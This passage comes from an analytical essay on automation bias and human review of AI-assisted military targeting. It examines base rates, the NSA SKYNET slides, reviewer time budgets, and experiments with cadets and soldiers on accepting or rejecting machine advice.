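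There is little direct evidence on fear of blame, which could make officers either less or more willing to follow a machine's recommendation. An officer who expects investigators to ask why he trusted a computer may demand so much corroboration that the courier drives away. Another may follow the software because he believes he would have to explain himself only if he overrode it. Which officer is being prudent depends on what the command investigates. A strike that kills a family may lead to an inquiry, but a dismissed warning comes to light only if someone later connects it to an attack.

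The most common reason to reject advice is confidence in one's own judgment. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices, which suggests that this confidence can be justified. But it is a problem when the software can detect something the expert can't, such as a truck's return to the same house on nine nights over three months. People also differ in which source they prefer. When Skitka gave students equally prominent readings from a computer and from gauges, they showed no preference on average, but one group leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

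Which of the two sets of pressures has more effect probably depends on feedback. Reviewers who soon learn that most flags are false will start to ignore them, including the true ones. In counter-terrorism, reviewers may never learn this, in which case people will keep thinking the program is more accurate than it is.

### Why most flags are false when targets are rare

Suppose a program searches the records of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are militants. It flags 90% of the militants and only 1% of everyone else. That is 900 militants and 9,990 other people, so about 8% of the people it flags are militants. The developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99%, because the program correctly classifies 989,010 innocent people as well.

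If a careful human reviewer then removes half of the false flags and mistakenly discards 5% of the true ones, 855 militants and 4,995 other people remain flagged. The share of correct flags rises to about 15%, so if the commander ordered an attack on everyone who remained, nearly six in seven of the people attacked would not be militants. The reviewer would have to remove 91% of the false flags to raise the share to 50%, and 99% to raise it to 90%.

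The odds that a person in this population is a militant are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, because the program is 90 times as likely to flag a militant as a non-militant (90% divided by 1%). The reviewer's approval then multiplies them by only 1.9 (95% divided by 50%). Her effect is small because she starts with a long list of people the program has already flagged, and she approves half of the innocent ones.

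| Stage of review | Militants left | Others left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's flags | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| One reviewer with other evidence | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |
| One reviewer who sees only the program's data | 855 | 8,991 | 9% |
| Four reviewers, each with separate evidence | 733 | 624 | 54% |

The third row shows what may happen when the reviewer has only the data that the program used. The program picked the 9,990 innocent people on the list because their records resemble a militant's, and those records will probably look like a militant's to her too. If she can recognise only one false flag in ten, and still discards 5% of the true ones, the share of correct flags barely changes. If she discards true and false flags at the same rate, her review does not change that share at all and loses some militants. A reviewer of the white pickup is in this position if she has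 only the two videos that the program compared.

A human reviewer can sometimes see evidence that the program didn't use. She may notice fuel drums in a video, for example, when the program has learned to recognise only trucks. The value of her review depends on whether she and the program make different mistakes. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) cites research that teams gain when the person and the machine have different information or different patterns of error. It also cites a pooled analysis of many studies in which the combination often failed to beat the better of the two alone. Calling someone who knows who sells diesel in the district would help her more than watching the video a third time.

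The example is also deliberately unfavourable to the software, because few commanders would search a whole province and attack everyone on the list. Suppose the staff uses the same program, unchanged, on 1,000 people who have visited known safe houses, and 100 of them are militants. It now flags 90 militants and nine others, so 91% of its flags are right. An error rate from one population therefore doesn't carry over to another, and some published rates are ambiguous even for the population they describe. The figure of about 10% reported for Lavender, an Israeli system, could in principle be the share of flags that were wrong or the share of innocent people flagged, and in a search for rare targets these would be very different numbers.

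### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has tried a search of this kind on a real population. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015, describes a programme that used phone records to find terrorist couriers in Pakistan. Analysts started with a handful of known couriers' phones and looked for others that "behave similarly". They scored about 55 million phones and deliberately did not trace who had called the known suspects. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reported that the calculation used 80 variables for each user.

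The NSA tested the method on seven known courier phones and 100,000 phones chosen at random, whose owners it assumed to be innocent. Analysts trained the program on six couriers, checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this until each courier had been left out once. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. With more training data, the NSA reduced this rate to 0.008%.

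Across 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18% means about 99,000 false flags, and a rate of 0.008% means about 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000 and the program found half, about 0.5% of its flags were correct at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower one. If there were 100, those shares were about 0.05% and 1%.

These estimates are shaky because they rest on so few cases. Half of seven phones is three or four, and with a sample that small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. If the seven couriers worked for one network and drove the same roads, the test shows only that the program could find another member of that network. The false-alarm rate also rests on few cases. In a test with 100,000 phones, 0.008% is eight phones, and each represents 550 in Pakistan, so a few more or fewer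 false alarms would change the forecast by thousands. The test also assumed that every random phone belonged to an innocent person, which probably made the program look less accurate than it was, since any courier among them would have counted as a false alarm.

The NSA also reported a "mean reciprocal rank" of about one tenth. This is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranked list. With seven couriers, one in second place and one in fifth would produce that figure even if the other five were thousands of places down, so it doesn't show that couriers typically came tenth.

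The analysts were encouraged by how many of the phones near the top of the list the agency was already monitoring. This overlap shows that the program agreed with the agency's earlier suspicions, which may have been wrong. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that the program picked out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, apparently because he often travelled to conflict areas to report. The NSA labelled him in its slides as a member of a terrorist group. A reviewer who had only his phone's movements would have had the same evidence as the program, and one who also checked the agency's files might have found its suspicion confirmed. To judge the match correctly, a reviewer would have needed to know that he was a journalist and to give that fact its proper weight.

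The slides caused wider alarm in February 2016. A commentary excerpted in the Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* linked them to a former NSA and CIA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata", and suggested that many of the dead may have been innocent. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated the suggestion and cited the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed in drone strikes in Pakistan. Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the program.

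The reply was that no one had shown that the scores led directly to strikes. The NSA called its results preliminary, and Popular Science cautioned that the slides were old and that the agency might since have refined or abandoned the method. The totals partly support the reply. Even if everyone killed by drones in Pakistan had been wrongly flagged, they would make up at most 4% of the 99,000, so if anyone used the list at all, something else narrowed it down. An intelligence agency also gains more from following a courier than from killing him. But a high score could have put a man under surveillance, and what the surveillance seemed to reveal could have led to a strike. The claim about thousands of deaths is unproven, but the criticism of the statistics doesn't depend on it.

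### How long a reviewer has

Review also takes time, and the speeds that officials and reporters quote for the Maven Smart System allow a rough budget. Assume that 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day and that one of them examines each nomination. Together they have 14,400 minutes. If 1,000 nominations arrive in a day, each gets about 14 minutes. If 5,000 arrive, each gets just under three. (Neither total necessarily counts nominations for attack.)

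These averages are generous in some ways, since they allow no time for meals, handovers, briefings or a slow computer. If these take a third of the shift, the averages fall to under ten minutes and under two minutes. If two people must examine each nomination, the original averages halve. Nominations also tend to arrive in bunches. If 100 arrive in an hour when ten reviewers are on duty, each nomination gets six minutes, even if the rest of the night is quiet.

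The averages are too pessimistic in another way, because some cases need much less time than others. A reviewer can dismiss an obvious ambulance in seconds. If the staff spends one minute on each of the 4,000 weakest nominations out of 5,000, more than ten minutes remain for each of the other 1,000. But the staff has to identify the weak cases from a one-minute look or rely on the program's own ranking, and a wrong dismissal at this point is hard to detect.

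For a case against a member of a hidden cell, even 14 minutes is short. The reviewer would need to watch the original video, ask who supplied the informant's report, and think about who else might visit both houses. If this took an hour, 20 people could review 240 nominations a day, and 5,000 nominations would require more than 400 people. A command with fewer reviewers has to accept fewer nominations, accept a backlog or shorten the review, and shortening the review is the easiest to do unannounced.

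### Groupthink and loss of skill

In the table, four reviewers raise the share of correct flags above one half only because each brings separate evidence and reaches a separate judgement. Groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts to keep agreement, undermines both conditions, so a team may not make up for a hurried individual as commanders may hope. For example, a lawyer who doubts the case against the pickup has to contradict colleagues who have already endorsed it.

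Three independent reviewers of the kind in the example would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to 38%. If the second and third merely endorse the first, the share stays at the 15% reached after the first review. The file carries three approvals in both cases, so a commander cannot tell from the number of approvals how confident to be.

Reviewers who work with AI may also lose the skill they need to check its recommendations. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' unaided ability to detect tumours was about 6% lower after three months of working with AI support. They say that research on skill loss is new and needs confirmation. Analysts' skills are probably at least as fragile, because analysts often lack the kind of feedback that doctors get from biopsies. New analysts might never develop the skill if they join a unit where the software has always made the first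 identification.

Di Santi and Florida propose two measures that would reveal such a decline. The first is the team's score minus the score of its better member working alone, divided by that better score. On Skitka's figures this gain is less than 1%, since students with the aid scored 88.67 and the aid alone was right 88 times. The second is the change over time in how well people perform when someone periodically switches the software off. A unit's output could rise while its score on the second measure fell, and its commander would notice nothing until the software failed. In Di Santi and Florida's computer simulation, preventing the loss of skill was not enough for a team to outperform its better member. The team improved only once they added a term through which human ability contributed to the result. Because they built that contribution into the model, the simulation clarifies their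 argument but is not evidence about real staffs.

### What an approval rate can show

Journalists and investigators often want to know how many machine recommendations a staff approved, because it is one of the few things a headquarters can count. This number does not show how well the staff reviewed them. Suppose two headquarters each review 1,000 nominations and approve 950, or 95%. At the first, 950 nominations are correct and the staff rejects the 50 bad ones. At the second, only 8% are correct and tired officers reject 50 at random, so they approve about 874 attacks on the wrong people.

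The approval rate depends heavily on what happens before the review. If analysts discard the weak matches before a lawyer sees them, she will approve most of what reaches her, however strict she is. Officers may also send a doubtful nomination back for more surveillance, which a clerk might not record as a rejection. A low rate is also hard to interpret, because it could come from careful reviewers, a poor program, or staff who have stopped trusting the software and dismiss good warnings along with the bad.

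Sometimes it is safer to leave a task to the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. She also argues that merely placing a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The Navy has good grounds for its instruction because it can see whether an aircraft clears the deck, but a staff that approves strikes on suspected couriers rarely has a comparable record of outcomes to rely on.

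Even when a reviewer has approved a mistaken recommendation, the approval alone isn't enough to establish why. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it hides several different causes of error and can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. More training in scepticism would not help a lawyer who had only three minutes, or whose folder contained no mention of the fuel drums.

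An investigator needs two approval rates to distinguish good judgement from blind trust, one for correct nominations and one for wrong ones. Staff who approve 95% of correct nominations and 10% of wrong ones are reviewing well, while staff who approve 95% of both are adding nothing. Skitka could calculate both rates because she had planted the errors and knew which six instructions were false. A headquarters seldom knows which nominations were correct, especially for trucks it decided not to strike.

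## Experiments on target identification with machine advice

In two linked experiments, people did the simple military task of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The researchers deliberately gave them some wrong advice, as Skitka had, and counted how often they accepted bad advice and how often they rejected good advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. In 2025 a team that included Horowitz gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as these civilians. The team also reported that both groups were about equally reluctant to accept correct advice, but that result may be due to how the team counted.

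### The aircraft task

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and found out at once whether they were right.

Participants then completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds in each to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In the five easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible for a careful person to classify it correctly. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, and when it was, participants could not check the advice against the picture.

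After giving a first answer, participants received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", with a sentence on how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. A well-tested adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while a poorly tested one was still in testing and training. The screen then showed participants their first answer again, and they kept or changed it. In a control condition, the team could not be reached, so the first answer stood.

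No real AI produced the advice. It was right or wrong at random, so every adviser, whether described as well tested or poorly tested, should have been right about half the time. Participants had no good way to discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only people in cities.

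Their main prediction, which they preregistered, drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know a little about a subject tend to overrate their knowledge. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to come closest to relying on it the right amount. They measured "AI background" with an index that combined a short quiz with questions about people's familiarity with AI and their experience of programming and everyday AI products.

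The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed the first answer after AI advice, with other characteristics held at their average.

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

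All four rows rise and then fall, as predicted. The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the rise because few people had much background in AI. Three quarters of the observations lay in roughly the bottom third of the combined scale, and only 25 of 9,016 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The statistical model also assumed a curve with a single bend, but this probably didn't distort the results much, since the raw averages had a similar shape.

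The curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the 25% at the peak is not an error rate. There is also no independent reason to treat 16% as the right amount of reliance, since a person could change 16% of her answers and be wrong every time.

An appendix to the paper comes closer to measuring good judgement. For participants who had done badly during practice, it compares how often they switched from a wrong answer to correct AI advice with how often they switched from a right answer to wrong advice. About half of these switches were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This gives better evidence than the curve does that people who know more about AI use its advice more selectively, but only for the participants who were weakest at the task.

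Participants changed their answers slightly more often, by about 1.7 percentage points, when the AI was described as well tested. This description mattered little to people who distrusted AI in general, and considerably more to those who trusted it. Well-tested human analysts persuaded people most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, participants preferred the AI to the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect software to do better than a human analyst when both are still being tested.

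Less skilled people also changed their answers more often. Those who got none of the five practice aircraft right did so after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. This could be sensible, because people who know they are bad at a task have good reason to take advice.

Many of the participants were bad at identifying targets. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, when guessing would score about 50%. If a person is guessing and an adviser described as extensively tested disagrees with her, she should probably change her answer. It would be harsh to call this automation bias, because the description gave her reason to think the adviser was accurate. An analyst who can read the picture herself has much less justification for deferring to the adviser.

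### The West Point cadets

The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the young civilians. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the general public on the grounds that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently.

To measure automation bias, the team used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could have checked the answer themselves. It counted an error whenever someone changed a first answer to match wrong advice. Civilians did this in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

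The team also fitted a statistical model that allowed for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice score. It estimated error rates of 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. These are about twice the 9.0% and 3.9% because the model used only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong, while the lower figures are shares of all trials with AI advice. The advice was wrong about half the time, which leaves about 796 trials for civilians and 258 for cadets. The civilians' 143 errors are 18% of their trials, and the cadets' 20 errors are just under 8% of theirs. The 18.2% and 8.3% are the relevant estimates of how often people follow a machine when it is mistaken.

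Even these rates are probably too low, because the denominator seems to include trials in which the wrong advice matched the participant's wrong first answer, so there was nothing to change. If so, the share of people who abandoned a correct answer because a machine contradicted it must be higher in both groups.

The difference between the groups looks real, but its size is uncertain. Each cadet received on average only about one piece of wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, and the cadets' overall result is based on 20 errors. The model's 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

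It isn't clear why the cadets did better. Neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted errors in the model, and the cadets still did better after adjusting for both. They knew more about AI, scoring 0.41 on the background index against the civilians' 0.25, and the curve from the first experiment suggests that this should have protected them. They were also more sceptical of AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that it is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while many more civilians agreed than disagreed.

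That fits the theory poorly but doesn't refute it, because the model included only a linear effect of AI background and could have missed a rise followed by a fall. Practice score also had no significant effect, although a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. Some of the cadets' advantage may have come from being better at recognising aircraft, and so needing advice less.

The cadets also paid more attention than the young civilians to the adviser's record. They changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% after advice from a poorly tested one. Whether the source was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made almost no difference to them. The young civilians changed about 11.5% of their answers regardless of the source's record. The researchers take this as a sign that the cadets had learned to match their confidence to the evidence for a system.

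The cadets' sensible response to the description is an encouraging sign of calibrated reliance, although the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right in this experiment. The same habit would help an analyst if her command described its software honestly and the description applied to the conditions she was working in. It could mislead her if a contractor had tested the program on clear desert video and she was using it on video of a wet town.

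In the study's summary table, cadets switched in 14% of the trials with advice and civilians in 23%, roughly double the 6.5% and 11.6% given in the text. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. The contrast between well-tested and poorly tested advisers may still hold, but 8.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often officers defer to a trusted machine.

### Whether the cadets really rejected good advice

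The study's other main result was algorithm aversion, which the researchers recorded in 45.1% of the civilians' trials and 44.4% of the cadets'. Since these figures are far higher than the rates of automation bias, they concluded that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. They also concluded that whatever made the cadets less gullible had not made them more willing to accept correct advice.

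The researchers write that they kept only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials gives reason to doubt this. Each participant completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice. The 702 civilians should therefore have produced about 1,560 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted their first answer, and the 236 cadets about 524. The published totals of 1,592 and 516 are close to these.

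Counting only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer should have left about half as many, or about 780 for civilians and 262 for cadets. The AI is right half the time, so it should contradict half of the participant's correct first answers and half of the incorrect ones, however good the participant is at the task.

The most likely explanation is that the totals include trials in which the AI's advice matched the participant's initial answer. This would badly distort the aversion figure, because the researchers defined following advice as changing one's answer to match it. If a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly, the AI also identifies it as friendly, and she keeps her answer, this method would record her as rejecting correct advice.

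The table shows roughly how the cadets' 516 trials would divide if the advice was right half the time and their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice.

| First answer | AI advice | Approximate trials | What keeping the first answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 199 | Agreement |
| Wrong | Right | 59 | Rejecting good advice |
| Right | Wrong | 199 | Resisting bad advice |
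| Wrong | Wrong | 59 | Agreement on a mistake |

On these assumptions, only about 59 trials gave a cadet the chance to reject correct advice. Even if the cadets had rejected it every time, the aversion rate would be 11%, not 44.4%. At least 170 of the 229 recorded rejections would therefore be cases in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The cadets' accuracy in the test rounds may have differed from their accuracy in practice, but it would have to be very low to make 44.4% possible.

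This way of counting would also explain why the two groups look so alike. A participant who classified every aircraft correctly without needing advice would appear averse in half of her trials. Any group that seldom changed its answers would score a little below 50%, whatever its members thought of algorithms.

This check uses only published totals, and settling the matter would require the data for individual trials. The totals would be the same if the researchers had counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's answer but had included advice from human analysts, although they describe the advice as coming from an AI. They fairly warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from other reasons for keeping an answer, such as confidence in one's own judgement. But a trial in which the advice agreed with the participant wouldn't show confidence prevailing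 over advice either.

This problem affects the finding on automation bias much less. Someone who changes a correct answer to match wrong advice has followed that advice, and including trials with no disagreement lowers the measured rate without adding false errors. The evidence that cadets follow bad advice less often than civilians is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they reject good advice equally often.

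### From cadets to a targeting staff

The study does not establish that training caused the cadets' result, because it did not randomly assign cadets to receive West Point's teaching on AI. West Point also selects its students, and 59% of the cadets in the study had a technical education, compared with 36% of the civilians. They may have been careful before they arrived. Reports of the study have nevertheless tended to treat it as evidence about training. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the academy's teaching on AI, including a year devoted to the theme of humans and machines, as the apparent reason for the result. Horowitz told Defense One that the result "suggests" training could be effective, and added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

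Differences between the two groups add further uncertainty. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one American academy, and the analysis did not adjust for country. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, while the cadets took it in 2025. The researchers argue that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher scores for AI background to the spread of AI tools in those three years. Students who have seen chatbots make errors may be warier of machine advice, with or without military training. Testing American civilian students and cadets in the same month would remove much of this doubt.

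Cadets also differ from a targeting staff. They average 22 years of age and have not spent months working night shifts with the same program. The researchers want to repeat the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers, whose experience could make them more or less prone to these errors.

The design may also make people look more independent than they would be at work. Every participant answered before seeing the advice, and people who have already committed to an answer probably find it easier to resist a machine's advice. An analyst who sees the program's label first risks anchoring on it. Skitka's students, who did not have to answer beforehand, followed about two thirds of their aid's wrong instructions, though her experiment differed in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

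Participants in the aircraft task also could not make an omission error, like missing the motorcycle at the west gate, because in each round they were asked about a single aircraft shown in the middle of the screen.

In the easier rounds, participants could also find the correct answer in the picture. The wing, wing tip and tail showed whether an aircraft was friendly, so a participant who looked carefully could overrule the machine with good reason. In counter-terrorism work, a truck's outline doesn't show whether the driver is a courier or sells diesel. This work is more like the harder rounds, which the team left out of its error rates because participants could not always verify the advice.

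Participants also worked alone, with no superior waiting for an answer. The researchers point out that an armed force could adopt procedures under which staff trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. If a rule required staff to accept every match above a certain score, a lieutenant who followed it might show no automation bias in an experiment and still pass on every false match above that score.

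Finally, wrong answers in the aircraft task did not kill anyone. People may become more cautious about a machine's advice when it could lead to civilian deaths. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel did so.

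## Experiments and surveys on strike decisions by soldiers and officers

The experiments that Schneier described come from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, ran them with his colleague Michael Gross, a political scientist, and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech. Soldiers had to approve or reject strikes, which is much closer to a targeting staff's work than identifying aircraft. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human analysts than from a program. This counts against the common fear that soldiers will simply defer to the machine, but it doesn't show how often they would catch its mistakes. A smaller Australian study did include deliberate mistakes in the machine's labels, and found no sign that the labels, right or wrong, changed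 what cadets did.

### Comparing a program with a human analyst

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page, describes two ways soldiers might respond to machine recommendations. They might defer to a machine because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about the machine's limits and about who is accountable for its errors.

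The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system in military use. They then ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel considered simulated strikes, with intelligence from either the system or human analysts. Expected collateral damage was high in some cases and lower in others. According to a commenter on Schneier's post who had read the paper, the second experiment also gave participants three points of source data for each strike.

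*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence than strikes based on AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. According to the essay, more detailed information eliminated the difference, but the paper's abstract claims only that explanations reduce the aversion to AI. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

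The essay gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and with this many participants even a modest gap would be statistically significant. If the researchers divided the participants evenly between the two experiments and the two sources, and each person judged one strike, then each experiment compared about 500 people with another 500. At that size, a gap of around six percentage points in approval would be significant. If each person judged several strikes, a smaller gap would be enough. With groups of this size, the second experiment could also have missed a real gap of a few points, so "eliminated" may be too strong.

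The reader's comment also lists personal traits associated with approving more strikes: vengefulness towards the adversary, being male, and conservative politics. People with more technological literacy were more certain of their decisions. As the reader describes them, the three traits predict willingness to strike rather than willingness to trust software. They still matter for human review, because after an attack that has killed friends of several people on a night shift, the analyst, the lawyer and the operations officer may all want revenge, and their three approvals would be less independent than they look.

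### What a preference for human analysts can show

To measure automation bias or algorithm aversion, a researcher has to know which recommendations were correct. The results Shereshevsky reports compare two sources of intelligence rather than correct recommendations with mistaken ones.

The measure of algorithm aversion in the Israeli experiments does not show how well staff catch a program's mistakes. Suppose a staff approves 60 of 100 strikes that analysts recommend and 50 of 100 that a program recommends, and half of the program's recommendations are wrong. By this measure, the ten-point gap makes the staff averse to the algorithm. But the gap would be the same whether the 50 approvals included five of the program's mistakes, which would mean the staff reviews well, or 25, which would be no better than chance.

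The gap may also reflect people's trust in colleagues more than their doubts about software. An officer who approves analysts' cases more readily may be trusting the analysts too much if they are no more accurate than the program. If they are more accurate, he is right to prefer them, and his choice should not be called "aversion".

The experiments test the reasonable prediction that soldiers accept a machine's output more easily than a colleague's because they find it more objective. Legal and ethical scholars often go further and assume that humans will simply approve whatever the machine recommends. Shereshevsky objects that they have repeated this so often, without evidence, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. His objection is fair, and a large experiment with soldiers on a realistic copy of a real system provides better evidence than a repeated assumption.

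The result for high collateral damage is partly reassuring. If officers hold a program to a higher standard when more civilians are at risk, they will approve fewer of its most dangerous proposals. But they can respond only to the harm they expect. If a collateral damage estimate left out two children asleep on a compound's roof, it would give an officer no special reason for caution.

The participants also judged only proposals to attack. Distrust that saves lives in those cases could lead to deaths when the program advises against a strike, and these experiments can't show which effect is larger.

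In the second experiment, explanations may have closed the gap by making participants more willing to approve the system's strikes, or by making them less willing to approve the analysts' strikes once they saw how thin the underlying data could be. The abstract mentions "more thoughtful evaluations of algorithmic recommendations", which would be good news if the extra thought led people to reject the wrong ones. But source data, such as two videos of white pickups placed side by side, can make a mistaken case look convincing.

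### An experiment without a backlog

Another of Schneier's readers wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because they knew that researchers were studying them. He contrasted the result with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. The result and the reports are compatible, because a person who thinks carefully about a single case when she knows that someone will analyse her answer may be less careful in the tenth hour of a shift. With 60 cases waiting and a commander who wants targets, she may approve what she would have questioned in the experiment.

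The experiments also don't capture the effect of habit. Participants are using the program for the first time, so they haven't seen a good record that could make them less vigilant. After eight months of use, an analyst has seen hundreds of the program's matches go unchallenged, and she may be much less cautious than she was on the first day. It would be useful to repeat the Israeli experiments with the same soldiers after they had worked with the replica at a realistic pace for several weeks.

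Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations" and asks readers to treat its findings with caution. He wants researchers to study which conditions raise or lower reliance on AI, which he considers essential for regulation that fits how people decide in practice.

He also thinks that the pace and scale of target production are a more serious danger than automation bias. He compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year, which is some 180 times as many. Even if officers were so averse to the system that they approved its targets only half as often as those of human analysts, they would still approve about 90 times as many strikes. On these figures, no plausible amount of aversion would offset the increase in volume, although the example assumes that a headquarters has enough reviewers,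 aircraft and weapons to keep up.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports a study with a different design, funded by the Australian Army. Each decision had a right answer, and the machine was sometimes wrong. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Ten had operated a remote weapon system before, in training or on a mission.

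Each cadet played a gunner who sat in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint and protected colleagues on foot. The cadet watched a video, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and clicked to fire. The briefing explained that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not make someone an enemy. The gunner could open fire only after a "positive identification of hostile intent".

The researchers filmed two series of clips, each about 20 seconds long. In one, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past a colleague with a gun or a phone. The right decision was to shoot if the person had a weapon and to hold fire if they had a camera or phone. Some clips had correct text labels, some had incorrect ones, and some had none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that recognises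 objects in video. Each cadet saw 12 clips.

In August 2024, 54 cadets watched clear video, and the labels had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help. In September they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 new cadets, and again found no significant effect. With clear video, cadets decided correctly in 78.6% of clips with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with a wrong one. With blurred video the figures were 69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2%, so the cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones. (The researchers attribute these percentages to the clips with the cabin, but they average exactly to the rates for both series together.)

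Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that optimists and pessimists about military AI both expect soldiers to take the machine's output into account. The two sides disagree only about whether this will do more good or harm. The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw for themselves instead of the machine's output.

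The cadets had good reason to ignore the labels. Correct and incorrect labels were equally common, so if a wrong label meant calling a camera a weapon or a weapon a camera, the labels were no better than a coin toss. The researchers had also told the cadets that labels could be wrong, and many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the program after its first mistake. Distrusting a program this inaccurate is calibrated reliance. The study therefore gives little evidence of how soldiers would treat a program that is right 95% of the time, which people tend to stop checking. The researchers suggest that future studies use labels that are right 80% of the time.

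The study was also small. In the blurred round, the cadets made about 108 decisions with each kind of label. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent suggests that, compared with wrong labels, correct ones could have done anything from lowering accuracy by 15 percentage points to raising it by 9. The study could easily have missed an effect the size of the one at West Point, where cadets changed their answer to match about 8% of wrong advice.

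### The people with the camera

The Australian results include a more troubling finding than the one about labels. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often a cadet made the right decision about each object when the clip had a wrong label. The clips showed a person in military clothing with the rifle or camera, and a woman with the gun or phone.

| Object | Right decision | Clear video | Blurred video |
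|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shoot | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | Hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun | Shoot | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | Hold fire | 86% | 74% |

By these estimates, cadets shot the person with the camera about two times in three when the video was clear and four times in five when it was blurred. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape, which they chose because soldiers and software both encounter objects that are new to them.

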